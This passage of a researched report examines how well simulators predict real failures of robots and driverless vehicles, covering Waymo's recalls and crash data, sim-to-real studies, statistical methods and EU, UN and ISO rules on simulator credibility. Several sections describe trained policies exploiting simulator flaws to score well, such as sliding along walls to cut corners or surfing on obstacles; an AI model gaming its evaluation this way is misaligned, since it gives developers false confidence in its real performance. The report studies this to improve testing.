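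A second recall on 19 November concerned police officers directing traffic. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes a collision in which a Waymo had followed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. To reproduce this, a simulator needs convincing hand signals, something to hide the officer at the wrong moment, and other drivers following the same signals, none of which would come from making the street look more realistic.

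### Waymo's crash record

The recalls have to be set against a good crash record. Waymo compares its driverless cars with estimates of how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance in the same areas. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Waymo's results through June 2026 imply roughly the following numbers:

| Kind of crash | Reduction | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
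|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% (841 fewer) | 1,026 | 185 |
| Any airbag deployed | 82% (357 fewer) | 435 | 78 |
| Serious injury or death | 95% (55 fewer) | 58 | 3 |

These crashes are much more common than deaths, so the same miles give a more precise estimate of their rate. Three serious crashes is still a small number, and allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Even 85% would be a large improvement, and only a very large error in the estimate for human drivers would remove it.

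The company's analysis has some outside support. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's research was peer reviewed and that the company reports its crashes to federal authorities. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety made its own comparison, using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the institute found 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police for Waymo than for human drivers, although Waymo's rate was higher in Austin. This result is not directly comparable with Waymo's 82% because it covers an earlier period and a different type of crash.

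A low average can also hide problems in a new place or on a new type of road. The cars drive only where Waymo has mapped the streets, and Waymo's human benchmarks cover surface streets, not freeways. The record therefore provides the least evidence about freeways, where the closed-lane incidents happened.

Waymo's record also doesn't isolate the simulator's contribution, because the company also tests on real roads, lets remote staff help its cars and keeps them away from conditions they handle badly. A good record could come from an accurate simulator, or from a mediocre one combined with careful limits on where the cars go.

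A crash count also leaves out hazards that don't cause a crash. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the eleven closed-lane incidents of October and November, so the figures in the table don't include them. California still called the freeway service an imminent hazard, because road workers could have been standing in those lanes.

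## Improving a simulator and checking its failures against real ones

Engineers who know where their simulator differs from reality can correct it. To find out whether the correction made simulated failures more like real ones, they need results from the same tests in the old simulator, the corrected one and the real world.

### A robot that slid along walls

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) made this comparison with LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot that had to drive to a given point. They set up three layouts of tall cardboard boxes in a 6.5 by 10 metre room, scanned each layout in 3D and loaded the scans into Habitat, one of the two simulators later used to train Spot. Nine policies each attempted five routes three times in every layout, both in the room and in simulation. The 405 real runs took 40.5 hours, while the scores for the 405 simulated runs took less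 than a minute to compute.

The researchers first used almost the same simulator settings as a 2019 navigation competition. With those settings, nearly every policy succeeded almost every time in simulation, but success rates in the real world varied widely.

Much of the difference came from collisions with walls. When the simulated robot drove into a wall at an angle, it slid along the wall, whereas the real robot's bump sensors made it stop. The policies had learned to use the sliding to cut corners. The simulator made this worse by measuring each slide as a straight line, which could pass through the wall, so a policy could score better than the best possible route.

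The researchers tried 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements, with and without sliding. The simulated results correlated best with the real ones when there was no sliding and no random error, so the researchers kept those settings.

| Comparison with the real robot | Competition settings | Best settings |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of success rates | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation of path efficiency | 0.603 | 0.875 |
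| Pairs of policies in the wrong order | 9 of 36 | 5 of 36 |
| Average error in path efficiency (0 to 1) | 0.14 | 0.05 |

The last row comes from the published scores for each policy. Both columns cover the same policies, so the improvement came entirely from the simulator.

But the researchers used the same nine policies in the same room both to choose the settings and to measure the improvement. The sample is also small. With only nine policies, the usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.844 would run from about 0.41 to 0.97.

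The choice of no random error is also suspicious, because real robots never move exactly as commanded. Kadian and colleagues suggest that their model of these errors may not have matched the real conditions. A search for the highest correlation can select a physically wrong setting if that setting compensates for a mistake elsewhere in the simulator.

Neither score measures danger, because a robot could collide up to 40 times in a run and still count as successful if it reached the goal.

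### Later uses of the same measure

Other researchers have since used this correlation to judge simulators. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compares vision models, the part of a policy that interprets camera images, on four tasks with real robots. Results from a standard simulated benchmark had a correlation of −0.475 with the real results, so models that did better in the benchmark tended to do worse on the robots. The correlation was 0.895 in simulations the researchers built to match the real experiments more closely. Several conditions changed at once, so the figures don't show which change mattered most.

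*EmbodiedSplat* (2025) reports correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 for navigation in scenes rebuilt from iPhone recordings using Gaussian splatting. *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects* (2026) applies the same measure to objects with moving parts.

A simulator can make an important mistake in ranking policies even when the correlation is high. *SimFoundry* (2026) therefore adds a second measure, the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, it finds the largest difference in real success between that policy and any other that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it. The measure is the average of these differences over all policies.

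Suppose three policies really succeed in 90%, 88% and 50% of attempts. If the simulator swaps the first two in its ranking, the differences in real success rate between each policy and the one it was swapped with are 2, 2 and 0 percentage points, which average 1.3. If it swaps the last two, the differences are 0, 38 and 38, which average 25.3. The second mistake matters far more to anyone choosing a policy.

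### Synthetic images that cause the same mistakes

Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024), in *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, looked at individual mistakes instead of average success. They describe four ways in which a synthetic image can match a real image of the same scene:

- Its pixels are nearly the same.
- It produces nearly the same internal signals in the neural network that looks for objects.
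- The network's output is nearly the same.
- The network gets the same safety-relevant objects right and wrong.

They call the last of these safety-aware fidelity. If the network misses a nearby car in both the real and the synthetic image, the synthetic image has this kind of fidelity because it reveals a real failure. If the network misses a very distant car only in the synthetic image, the image still qualifies because the distant car poses no immediate danger.

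A neural network may make different mistakes on a simulated image and a real one that look almost identical, because its answer can change after a change too small for a person to see. Cheng and colleagues show that similar pixels guarantee similar output only if the difference between the images is small enough for the network's answer to be stable.

To test the idea, the researchers took 90 photographs from KITTI, a public collection of street scenes, and converted each into three synthetic versions. One imitated the look of the CARLA simulator. An image generator produced the other two, one from the edges in the photograph and one from a map of distances. Because each version was based on a photograph, its cars stayed in the same places, and the researchers could compare them one by one. They treated an object as safety-relevant if it looked large enough in the picture, which they admit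 is an oversimplification.

They then ran three object detectors on the images and counted two kinds of mismatch. A mismatch was false confidence if the detector found an object in the synthetic image but missed it in the photograph, and a false alarm if it did the reverse.

The researchers tuned the synthetic images with a filter that adjusted contrast, brightness and sharpness, with five levels for each, and looked for the combination with the fewest mismatches. The table gives the mismatch counts for the best and worst of the 125 combinations.

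| Detector | CARLA style | Drawn from edges | Drawn from distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 105 / 123 | 216 / 231 | 230 / 240 |
| Faster R-CNN | 215 / 244 | 475 / 512 | 592 / 610 |
| SSD300 | 105 / 130 | 107 / 117 | 240 / 256 |

The best combination had 3–19% fewer mismatches than the worst. The researchers don't give a figure for the unfiltered images, but leaving all three settings unchanged was one of the 125 combinations, so tuning removed at most 3–19% of the mismatches, and probably less. Even the best result left more than one mismatch per photograph.

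Changing the generator often made a much bigger difference. With FCOS, even the worst CARLA-style images had 123 mismatches, fewer than the best images from the other two generators, which had 216 and 230.

The best filter settings also differed between detectors, so engineers might have to retune the images after changing the perception software. The researchers selected and scored the settings on the same 90 photographs. They assume the settings will work for new scenes but leave testing this to future work.

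They also minimised the total number of mismatches, which can fall even when the more dangerous kind increases. Suppose tuning reduces false alarms from 60 to 30 but increases false confidence from 60 to 75. The total falls from 120 to 105, but tests on the synthetic images now miss more real failures.

A separate trial used ChatGPT to describe photographs and DALL-E 3 to draw new images from the descriptions. The researchers could not control the number and positions of the cars precisely enough to compare them one by one, so they compared how often the detector missed nearby objects overall, which is a much weaker test.

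### Waabi's realism score

Waabi, a developer of self-driving trucks, compares whole drives. Its engineers rebuild a real drive in the simulator, run the same version of the driving software and measure how far apart the real and simulated paths are. The score is

realism = (1 − average relative distance) × 100.

In *Simulator realism*, Urtasun (2025) claims a score of 99.7% for the company she founded. She doesn't say how many drives this covers or what the distance is relative to. If it's relative to the length of the drive, 0.3% of a 500-metre drive is 1.5 metres, which could put a truck partly in the next lane.

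Her five examples score between 99.0% and 99.8%, and all are routine manoeuvres such as changing lanes or letting other vehicles merge. An average over mostly routine driving is little evidence of how well the simulator reproduces hazards. If 999 drives scored 99.8% and one scored zero, the average would still be 99.7%. In the drive that scored zero, the real truck could have failed to brake while the simulated truck stopped in time.

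Comparing the same drive in simulation and in reality is still a sound method because, as Urtasun points out, a simulated vehicle and a real one may brake hard equally often for different reasons. One may brake because it falsely detects pedestrians in crowds, and the other because of shredded tyres on the motorway. Comparing only the totals would miss this difference, as it would have in the tests of the pedestrian warning system in two simulators.

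### How an imperfect simulator can reduce real testing

Paired tests can also reduce the number of real tests that engineers need, even if the simulator gives the wrong failure rate. Suppose engineers want to know how often a robot fails across all the situations it will meet. They could proceed as follows:

1. They pick situations at random and test each one both in reality and in the simulator.
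2. They run the simulator alone on a very large number of situations from the same source.
3. They check whether the paired situations were harder or easier than average in the simulator.
4. They correct the real failure rate for this.

For example, suppose the robot fails 12 of 100 real tests and 15 of the 100 matching simulated ones, but only 10% of 100,000 simulated tests. The 100 situations were harder than average by 5 percentage points in the simulator. If a difference of one point in simulation typically goes with 0.6 points in reality, the corrected real failure rate is

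12 − 0.6 × (15 − 10) = 9%.

Statisticians call the simulated result a control variate. Let Y be the result of a real test and X the result of the matching simulated test, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Let Ȳ and X̄ be their averages over n pairs, and let M be the simulator's average over a practically unlimited number of runs. The corrected estimate is

Ȳ − β(X̄ − M),

and its variance, which measures how much it would vary from one sample to the next, is

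[Var(Y) − 2β Cov(X, Y) + β² Var(X)] / n.

This is smallest when β = Cov(X, Y) / Var(X). If ρ is the correlation between X and Y, the variance is then

(1 − ρ²) Var(Y) / n.

Without the simulator, the variance of the estimate would be Var(Y)/n. The simulator multiplies this variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real results, so the engineers can reach the same precision with that fraction of the real tests. Instead of 1,000 tests, they need 910 if ρ is 0.3, 640 if it is 0.6 and 190 if it is 0.9. Most of the savings therefore come at high correlations.

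A simulator that gets the failure rate wrong can still be useful, because a constant error affects X̄ and M equally and cancels. But the situations that cause trouble in the simulator should also cause trouble in reality. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite Sim2Val, which uses paired measurements and control variates to improve estimates of real-world performance. They caution that such methods depend on explicit assumptions and don't provide a general confidence score for a simulator.

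The formula applies only if the real tests are a random sample of the situations the machine will meet. The 23 runs in the track comparison don't meet this condition, because the researchers chose them based on their simulated results. Otherwise, their correlation of about 0.61 between simulated and real verdicts would cut 1,000 tests to about 630.

The correlation must also be between individual tests. The 0.844 correlation for LoCoBot was calculated from the average success rates of nine policies, so it cannot be used in the formula. The engineers also need many simulated runs. With ρ at 0.9 but only 10,000 extra runs, they would need about 207 real tests instead of 190.

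Rare failures reduce the benefit. Suppose 1% of tests fail in reality, 1% fail in simulation, and half of the real failures also occur in simulation. Then

ρ = (0.005 − 0.01²) / (0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 0.49,

and the engineers still need about 755 of the 1,000 real tests. If the two sets of failures never overlapped, the simulated and real verdicts would agree in 98% of tests, yet the correlation would be slightly below zero and the simulator would save nothing. The engineers also have to estimate ρ and β from the paired tests, and 190 tests with a 1% failure rate would contain only about two real failures.

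### When the simulated failure rate matches the real one

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, propose a test for simulators that engineers want to use to estimate risk. The engineers choose a tolerance ε and a confidence level, such as 95%. The simulator passes if its estimated failure rate is within ε of the real estimate with at least that confidence. The difference between the two estimates has three parts:

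simulated estimate − real estimate = sampling error in simulation + simulator bias + sampling error in reality.

Running the simulator more times reduces the sampling errors but not the bias, which is the difference between the true failure rates in simulation and in reality.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with an invented example in which a car has near misses in 17 of 500 real situations (3.4%) and the tolerance is 2 percentage points.

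| Simulator | Simulated near misses | Simulated rate | Confidence that the difference is within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45 of 2,000 | 2.25% | 83% |
| Original, more runs | 102 of 4,000 | 2.55% | 91% |
| Improved | 58 of 2,000 | 2.9% | Just over 95% |

Only the improved simulator passes. The second row overstates the benefit of extra runs, because the simulated rate also happened to move closer to the real one. If the simulated rate had stayed at 2.25%, doubling the runs would have raised the confidence only from 83% to 84%. Most of the remaining uncertainty came from the 500 real situations.

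In the example, the engineers then run the improved simulator on 50,000 situations and get a rate of 2.83%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.69% to 2.98%. This narrow interval is for the simulator's rate, not the car's. The 500 real situations alone are compatible with a rate from about 1.8% to 5.0% for the car, and the simulated ones don't narrow that range unless there are other reasons to trust the simulator. Zhao and colleagues say that engineers would need to combine the statistics with evidence that the physical models are appropriate and that the developers built the simulator well, but they leave the method for doing so to future work.

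The test is weakest for rare failures. If a car fails in one in 10,000 real situations, there is a 95% chance that a sample of 500 contains no failures. A simulator in which the car can never fail would match that result.

Simulated and real tests can also have equal failure rates but different failures, so the researchers see their measure as an addition to image-by-image comparisons such as those of Cheng and colleagues. They would also like a version that treats the two kinds of mistake differently, because false alarms may be tolerable but a hazard that the simulator misses can be catastrophic.

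### Which simulated failures are worth fixing

Even an accurately simulated failure may contribute little to real risk. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of faults each caused a failure, on average, only once in 5,000 years of operation. Finding and fixing many such faults would make the software look much better but hardly change its reliability.

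Engineers can test every kind of situation equally or in proportion to how often it occurs. The better choice depends on which kind of situation triggers the fault. Suppose they divide driving into 50 kinds of situation and have time for 5,000 tests. Suppose also that the software has one fault, which causes a failure in 2% of the tests of one kind of situation.

A fault may appear in only one kind of driving situation. If that kind makes up 0.1% of real driving, a set of simulator tests that matches real driving proportions includes it about five times and has a 10% chance of revealing the fault. A set that tests every kind equally includes it 100 times and has an 87% chance. If the kind makes up 20% of real driving, the proportional set includes it about 1,000 times and almost certainly reveals the fault, while the equal set still has an 87% chance. The researchers conclude that neither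 method is always better. Both calculations assume that the simulator reproduces the failure.

### What tuning cannot fix

Tuning reduces a simulator's response error in the situations that engineers have measured, but it leaves coverage error unchanged because it does not add the situations they left out. For example, the LoCoBot tests used tall boxes because the camera and the lidar could both sense them easily. Tables and chairs have only narrow supports at the height of the lidar, which the robot used to locate itself. The correlation of 0.844 therefore does not measure how well the simulator would predict failures around chair legs. The Waymo World Model can generate unrecorded scenes, but this helps only if engineers ask for the right ones and the scenes play out realistically.

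Fixing one simulator error does not stop a learning program from exploiting another. Kadian and colleagues mention simulated creatures that evolved to be tall and moved by falling and somersaulting instead of learning to walk. They also mention OpenAI's hide-and-seek players, which used a physics flaw to surf on top of obstacles. A policy trained in the corrected simulator may find a flaw that the previous nine policies never used, and the correlation measured with those nine would then overstate how well the simulator predicts real performance. Engineers can guard against this by testing newly trained policies on the real robot after each change to the simulator.

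A learner can earn a high score by exploiting errors that make the simulator too forgiving, which creates false confidence. A program that searches for failures instead exploits errors that make the simulator too harsh, so it may report failures that would not happen in reality. A simulator that is accurate on average can therefore give misleading results in both cases, because both programs seek out the situations where it is inaccurate.

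Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that an update may bring a simulator closer to reality in some conditions and change how well it matches reality in others, so engineers have to reconsider which earlier comparisons still apply.

### What 235 studies measured

Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies, of which 179 (76%) tried to reduce the reality gap in tests of automated vehicles. Only 61 of the 235 used at least two of the four families of measurements in the table below, nine used at least three, and three used all four.

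| What the studies measured | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Sensor data and perception | 107 |
| Behaviour of the driving software | 96 |
| Vehicle motion | 37 |
| Safety outcomes | 34 |

A study that measures only image quality cannot show whether better images lead to more realistic failures. A study that uses several kinds of measure may not show this either, because it can measure sensor errors and collisions separately without testing whether one causes the other. The reviewers did not determine how many studies established such a link. They recommend changing one property of the simulator at a time and checking whether the vehicle's behaviour and the test result also change.

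Of the 103 studies that tried to reduce the gap without also measuring it, only 45 directly compared matching simulated and real cases, and 15 had no substantive evaluation. Outsiders can rarely repeat the analysis because 188 of the 235 studies released no code, data or other material.

Lambertenghi and colleagues also want researchers to publish collections of paired tests with all four combinations of simulated and real verdicts. A single agreement rate does not distinguish missed failures from false alarms. Suppose ten of 100 real tests fail, and two simulators each match the real verdict in 95 tests. One simulator reproduces all ten failures but adds five false alarms, while the other has no false alarms but misses five failures.

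## What safety rules ask a simulator to prove

A company that wants to sell a driverless vehicle in the European Union needs approval from a national authority, and part of its safety evidence can come from a simulator. The authority has to decide whether to trust the simulator's results, so EU law provides for a credibility assessment, a structured review of whether the simulator is good enough for the tests the manufacturer ran in it. The rules for industrial robots have no equivalent and concentrate on the finished machine, which somebody can inspect and measure.

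### The EU's credibility assessment

Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 lists five properties of a credible simulator. The manufacturer has to show what the simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its programs and data are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the vehicle's operational design domain. The evidence goes into a "simulation handbook", which the manufacturer has to maintain for as long as it uses the simulator.

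The table gives the handbook's main contents, with invented examples for a simulator that tests how a car brakes for pedestrians.

| What the manufacturer documents | Example |
|---|---|
| Range of valid use | Dry roads in daylight, at up to 50 kilometres per hour |
| Assumptions and limitations | Pedestrians never run, and the simulated lidar ignores wet clothing |
| Source of the data | Which track runs supplied the braking measurements |
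| Errors in the calculation | Halving the time step moves the stopping point by less than a centimetre |
| Sensitivity | Tyre grip and lidar range affect the result most |
| Validation | Detection rate, the car's path and the start of braking, in the simulator and on a track |
| Uncertainty | How far the real stopping distance could be from the simulated one |

The regulation sets no general limit on the difference between simulated and real results. The manufacturer chooses a tolerance and has to justify it for the purpose of the test. The authority assesses the documents and may run its own physical tests. One company could therefore accept position errors of 20 centimetres and another, using the same simulator, errors of 1 metre, and the authority would have to judge whether each had a good reason.

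Uncertainty has to lead to a safety margin. Suppose a simulated car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour reacts in 0.3 seconds, brakes at 7 metres per second squared and stops in about 18 metres. If the real reaction time could differ by 0.05 seconds and the real braking by 0.5 metres per second squared, the stopping distance could change by about 0.7 metres and 1.0 metre respectively. Combining the two as independent errors gives

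√(0.7² + 1.0²) ≈ 1.2 m.

A simulated stop 2 metres short of the pedestrian would then pass, but 1 metre would be too close. The manufacturer must also estimate the uncertainty from the model's design, for example by comparing different modelling approaches. If a second braking model stopped the car 0.8 metres further on, the combined uncertainty would rise to about 1.5 metres.

These requirements mainly address response error. For coverage, the regulation calls for validation scenarios that span the operational design domain as far as possible. It also calls for a selection good enough for the simulator to perform the same way in scenarios that were not selected, though no finite set of comparisons can guarantee this.

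The regulation partly compensates for this by requiring manufacturers to report on vehicles in use. Each year, they must show that the vehicles' safety performance is consistent with what the authority assessed before sale. If a manufacturer changes its vehicles to fix a significant problem it had not anticipated, it must report the new scenario within a month. These reports can correct a coverage error, but only after a real vehicle has encountered the situation.

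### The 2026 rules

The EU amended the regulation in March 2026 but left the credibility assessment unchanged. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds requirements for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to and from a parking space. Until then, the EU had allowed at most 1,500 registrations a year for each type of driverless vehicle. The Commission decided to lift that limit for valet parking first.

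Valet parking has an unusually restricted environment for a road vehicle. The car may not exceed 30 kilometres per hour and must avoid colliding with anything in its path. The rules can therefore list specific tests, which would be much harder to do for a whole city. Testers put a small object in the car's way at up to eight kinds of place, such as behind a curve or just past the top of a ramp. They also cover a sensor, cut the wireless connection and place objects that contrast weakly with the background. The approval authority sets the pass marks for these tests, but the manufacturer proposes the tolerance for its simulator.

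The UN's rules have a wider scope. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. There are two documents because they fall under separate treaties. UN Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's approvals, and the Global Technical Regulation belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists Regulation 185 as adopted at the June session.

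Adoption of the Global Technical Regulation doesn't make it national law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says that each member is expected to start its own process to adopt all or part of the text, and that a member that finds it can't must tell the forum why. China's representative said in January that China's national regulation would build on the draft but add more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

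In 2024, a working group began turning guidelines into provisions on simulator credibility, and both UN documents grew out of those guidelines. Manufacturers have to combine simulation with track tests and driving on real roads. They also have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence that the vehicle is safe for its intended use. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls this a "safety assurance" approach, in contrast to a single pass mark.

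According to Elliot London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, the January draft required manufacturers to state a simulator's scope, limitations, assumptions and sources of uncertainty, estimate its numerical errors, and explain any differences between simulated and real results. The draft set no level of fidelity but required quality to be proportionate to risk. London works for rFpro, which sells driving simulators and gains from stricter demands on them, though his account is close to the published EU text. GlobalAutoRegs records an amendment, proposed shortly before the vote, that added a paragraph requiring manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulator separately.

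Authorities may also run some confirmatory tests in a simulator. Under proposed guidance that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, these tests should stay within the simulator's scope and capability. The documented range of valid use therefore matters to the authority too, since a simulated test in snow would reveal little about the car if the manufacturer had validated the simulator only on dry roads.

### What the robot rules ask for

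ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, has one part for the robot and another for the cell around it. The 2025 edition, the first revision since 2011, incorporates most of ISO/TS 15066, the source of the separation-distance formula. The integrator, the company that builds the cell, has to assess the cell's hazards, choose protective measures and check that they work. It can check them through inspection, practical tests, measurement and reviews of drawings and circuit diagrams.

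In a shared cell, physical measurement matters most for stopping and for contact. The robot's manufacturer supplies stopping times and distances for different loads and speeds, but the scanner and safety controller add delays. The integrator therefore has to find out how quickly the whole system stops, usually by measuring it, before calculating the minimum distance to the worker. If the robot is allowed to touch people, engineers check the force and pressure with an instrument that uses a spring and padding to imitate the body. The standard describes how to do this.

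Simulation can help the integrator decide what to measure. For example, a simulation with a virtual worker might show that the arm hits a person hardest when it is stretched out over the table with a heavy part in its gripper. The integrator can then place the instrument at that point on the real table. If the simulated and measured forces differ, the integrator bases the decision on the measured one, so an error in the simulator's stiffness value does little harm. But the simulation could still identify the wrong point, and the integrator would then miss the worst collision.

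The EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, requires manufacturers to assess a machine's risks and keep a technical file that includes the results of calculations, tests and inspections. A simulation can go into this file as a calculation. For autonomous machines whose safety depends on sensor data, the file must also describe, where appropriate, the system's capabilities and limits and how its developers tested and validated it. Unlike the vehicle rules, the regulation doesn't list what a simulator has to prove.

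The difference makes sense because an integrator can measure the one cell that matters, while a vehicle manufacturer cannot measure every junction. The robot rules can therefore require little of the simulator, but the manufacturer has to rely on simulated tests and show why they are credible. The weakness of the robot approach is that measuring stopping time and force doesn't reveal that a worker can walk around a sensor mat and reach behind the fence. An engineer has to think of that possibility or a simulation has to produce it, and no robot rule specifies how realistic a virtual worker has to be.

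### Evidence in proportion to risk

A standard for medical devices offers a general way to decide how much proof a model needs. ASME, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, published V&V 40 in 2018 (the letters stand for verification and validation). It asks engineers to proceed roughly as follows:

1. They state the question that the model should help to answer.
2. They define exactly how they will use the model, and what other evidence they will have.
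3. They judge the model's influence on the decision, and how serious the consequences would be if the decision were wrong.
4. They set requirements for the model's validation that grow with both.
5. They test the model and decide whether it meets them.

Suppose a company designs a stent, a small tube that holds an artery open. If the company uses a computer model to choose which size to test in the laboratory, the test can still reveal a mistake. If the model replaces the laboratory test, no other check will catch its errors before they affect a patient. The company therefore needs much stronger evidence that the model is accurate in the second case, even though the model and the possible harm are the same.

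The EU's vehicle regulation sorts simulation tools into three groups by the same two factors, the consequences for human safety and how much the simulated results influence the driving system. Some tools need the full credibility assessment, some need it only if the assessor says so, and others don't need it.

When a robot arm works beside a person, an integrator has to decide where a laser scanner should begin to stop the arm. If the simulated stopping time is a tenth of a second too short, the zone can be 16 to 21 centimetres too narrow, as in the earlier example, and the arm may hit the worker. If the integrator sets the zone entirely from the simulation, the simulator has a lot of influence over a decision that could injure someone. It would therefore need validation on the real arm with the heaviest part, at full speed and full reach, including the scanner's delay. If the integrator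 uses the simulator only to compare layouts and then measures the stopping time in the finished cell, much weaker validation is enough.

Suppose a robotaxi operator wants to return its cars to the freeway after fixing software that let them drive into construction zones. A car that enters a closed lane could kill a road worker. The operator could stage closures on a track, with a different random layout of cones and signs each time. After 299 runs without a failure, it could be 95% confident that the car enters fewer than 1% of such closures. At the GoMentum pace of 25 runs per half-day, this would take about six days.

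Even at a failure rate of 1%, a fleet that passes 1,000 road closures a day would drive into ten of them. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the operator would need almost 30,000 runs, or about 600 days on a test track. It would have to rely heavily on simulation instead, so it would need to validate its simulator against real sensor data from cones at night, in rain and behind lorries.

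This principle is harder for the robotaxi operator to satisfy than for the robot integrator. The integrator can take a day of measurements and rely less on the simulator, while the operator needs the simulator because there are too few physical tests. Validation data tend to be scarce where the simulator has a lot of influence and the potential harm is severe, and requiring more evidence does not make more data available. The operator can still reduce the risk in other ways, such as keeping its cars off freeways with roadworks.

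### How engineers decide in practice

Companies combine several kinds of evidence. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who develop or test automated driving systems, each from a different company. The companies were in Sweden, China, Germany, the UK, Japan and Belgium, and six had more than 10,000 employees.

The participants judged a simulator's fidelity by what it would be used to test. A simulator can be adequate for testing how a car plans its route and controls its speed but unsuitable for testing how it detects objects, because lighting, shadows and reflections are difficult and expensive to reproduce. This agrees with the model-car experiments, in which ideal simulated sensor data hid failures that occurred on the real track.

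They also chose the test environment based on the evidence they needed. Simulation lets developers run many tests and try dangerous situations, while real hardware reveals delays and faults that software alone doesn't show. One engineer said that a neural network can behave differently once developers have compressed it and installed it on the vehicle's computer. A simulation that runs the original network on a powerful workstation wouldn't reveal this, even if its streets were highly realistic. Two participants wanted to move suitable tests into simulation, but physical tests were still necessary where the results depended mainly on hardware, sensors or communication delays.

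No participant described a general rule for when to stop testing. Participants used requirements, coverage figures, mileage targets and comparisons with human drivers, and two said they also relied on experience when the figures were inconclusive. Two others said time and resources limited how much they could test. One company organised its evidence into a formal safety argument, but its analyst found it hard to say what "safe enough" meant.

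Song and colleagues relied on what participants said they do and did not check it against test records. Seven of the nine participants were existing contacts of the researchers or their industrial partners, and none was based in the United States. The study is good evidence that companies face these problems, but it cannot show how common each practice is.

### Whether a general threshold is possible

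*Unsettled Issues in Determining Appropriate Modeling Fidelity for Automated Driving Systems Simulation* (Beiker, 2019) lists how to quantify a model's fidelity among the industry's open questions. That question was still partly open in May 2026, when up to 55 people attended a workshop on extending virtual testing to other UN vehicle rules. Most supported using the text of the new automated-driving regulation as a basis, but participants still had to agree on uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels (GlobalAutoRegs, *Introduction of Virtual Testing*, 2026).

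London doubts that one accuracy figure could work, because a simulator's accuracy depends on how its users configure it. The same program can draw a street with or without realistic reflections, so a certificate for the program would be little evidence that a particular test was accurate. Even a fixed configuration can be accurate enough for one purpose and not for another. If a regulator required simulated and real pedestrian detection rates to agree within one percentage point, a simulator that showed 99.5% instead of the real 98.5% would pass, even though the real system would miss pedestrians three times as often as the simulated one.

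One participant in the interview study said that companies rarely share comparable results, sensor configurations or test procedures. Participants suggested common standards and shared benchmarks to fix this. Without them, an authority has little to compare each manufacturer's tolerance with, and a company under pressure to release a product has a reason to choose a loose one. London's company belongs to a group that is developing common measures of simulation quality at ASAM, an organisation that develops standards for vehicle testing.

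The two positions are compatible if everyone uses the same measures but the limits depend on the use. Every manufacturer could report the error in braking distance and the rate of undetected pedestrians in the same way, and the authority could demand smaller errors at higher speeds or when no track test backs up the result. Fixed limits have worked for a narrow purpose. The carmakers behind the Realistic Robot Simulation project could agree on limits for joint angles and motion times because they all wanted to predict the same kinds of movement. For a car in city traffic, an authority would need a separate limit for each kind of test, and someone would still have to decide which kinds to include.
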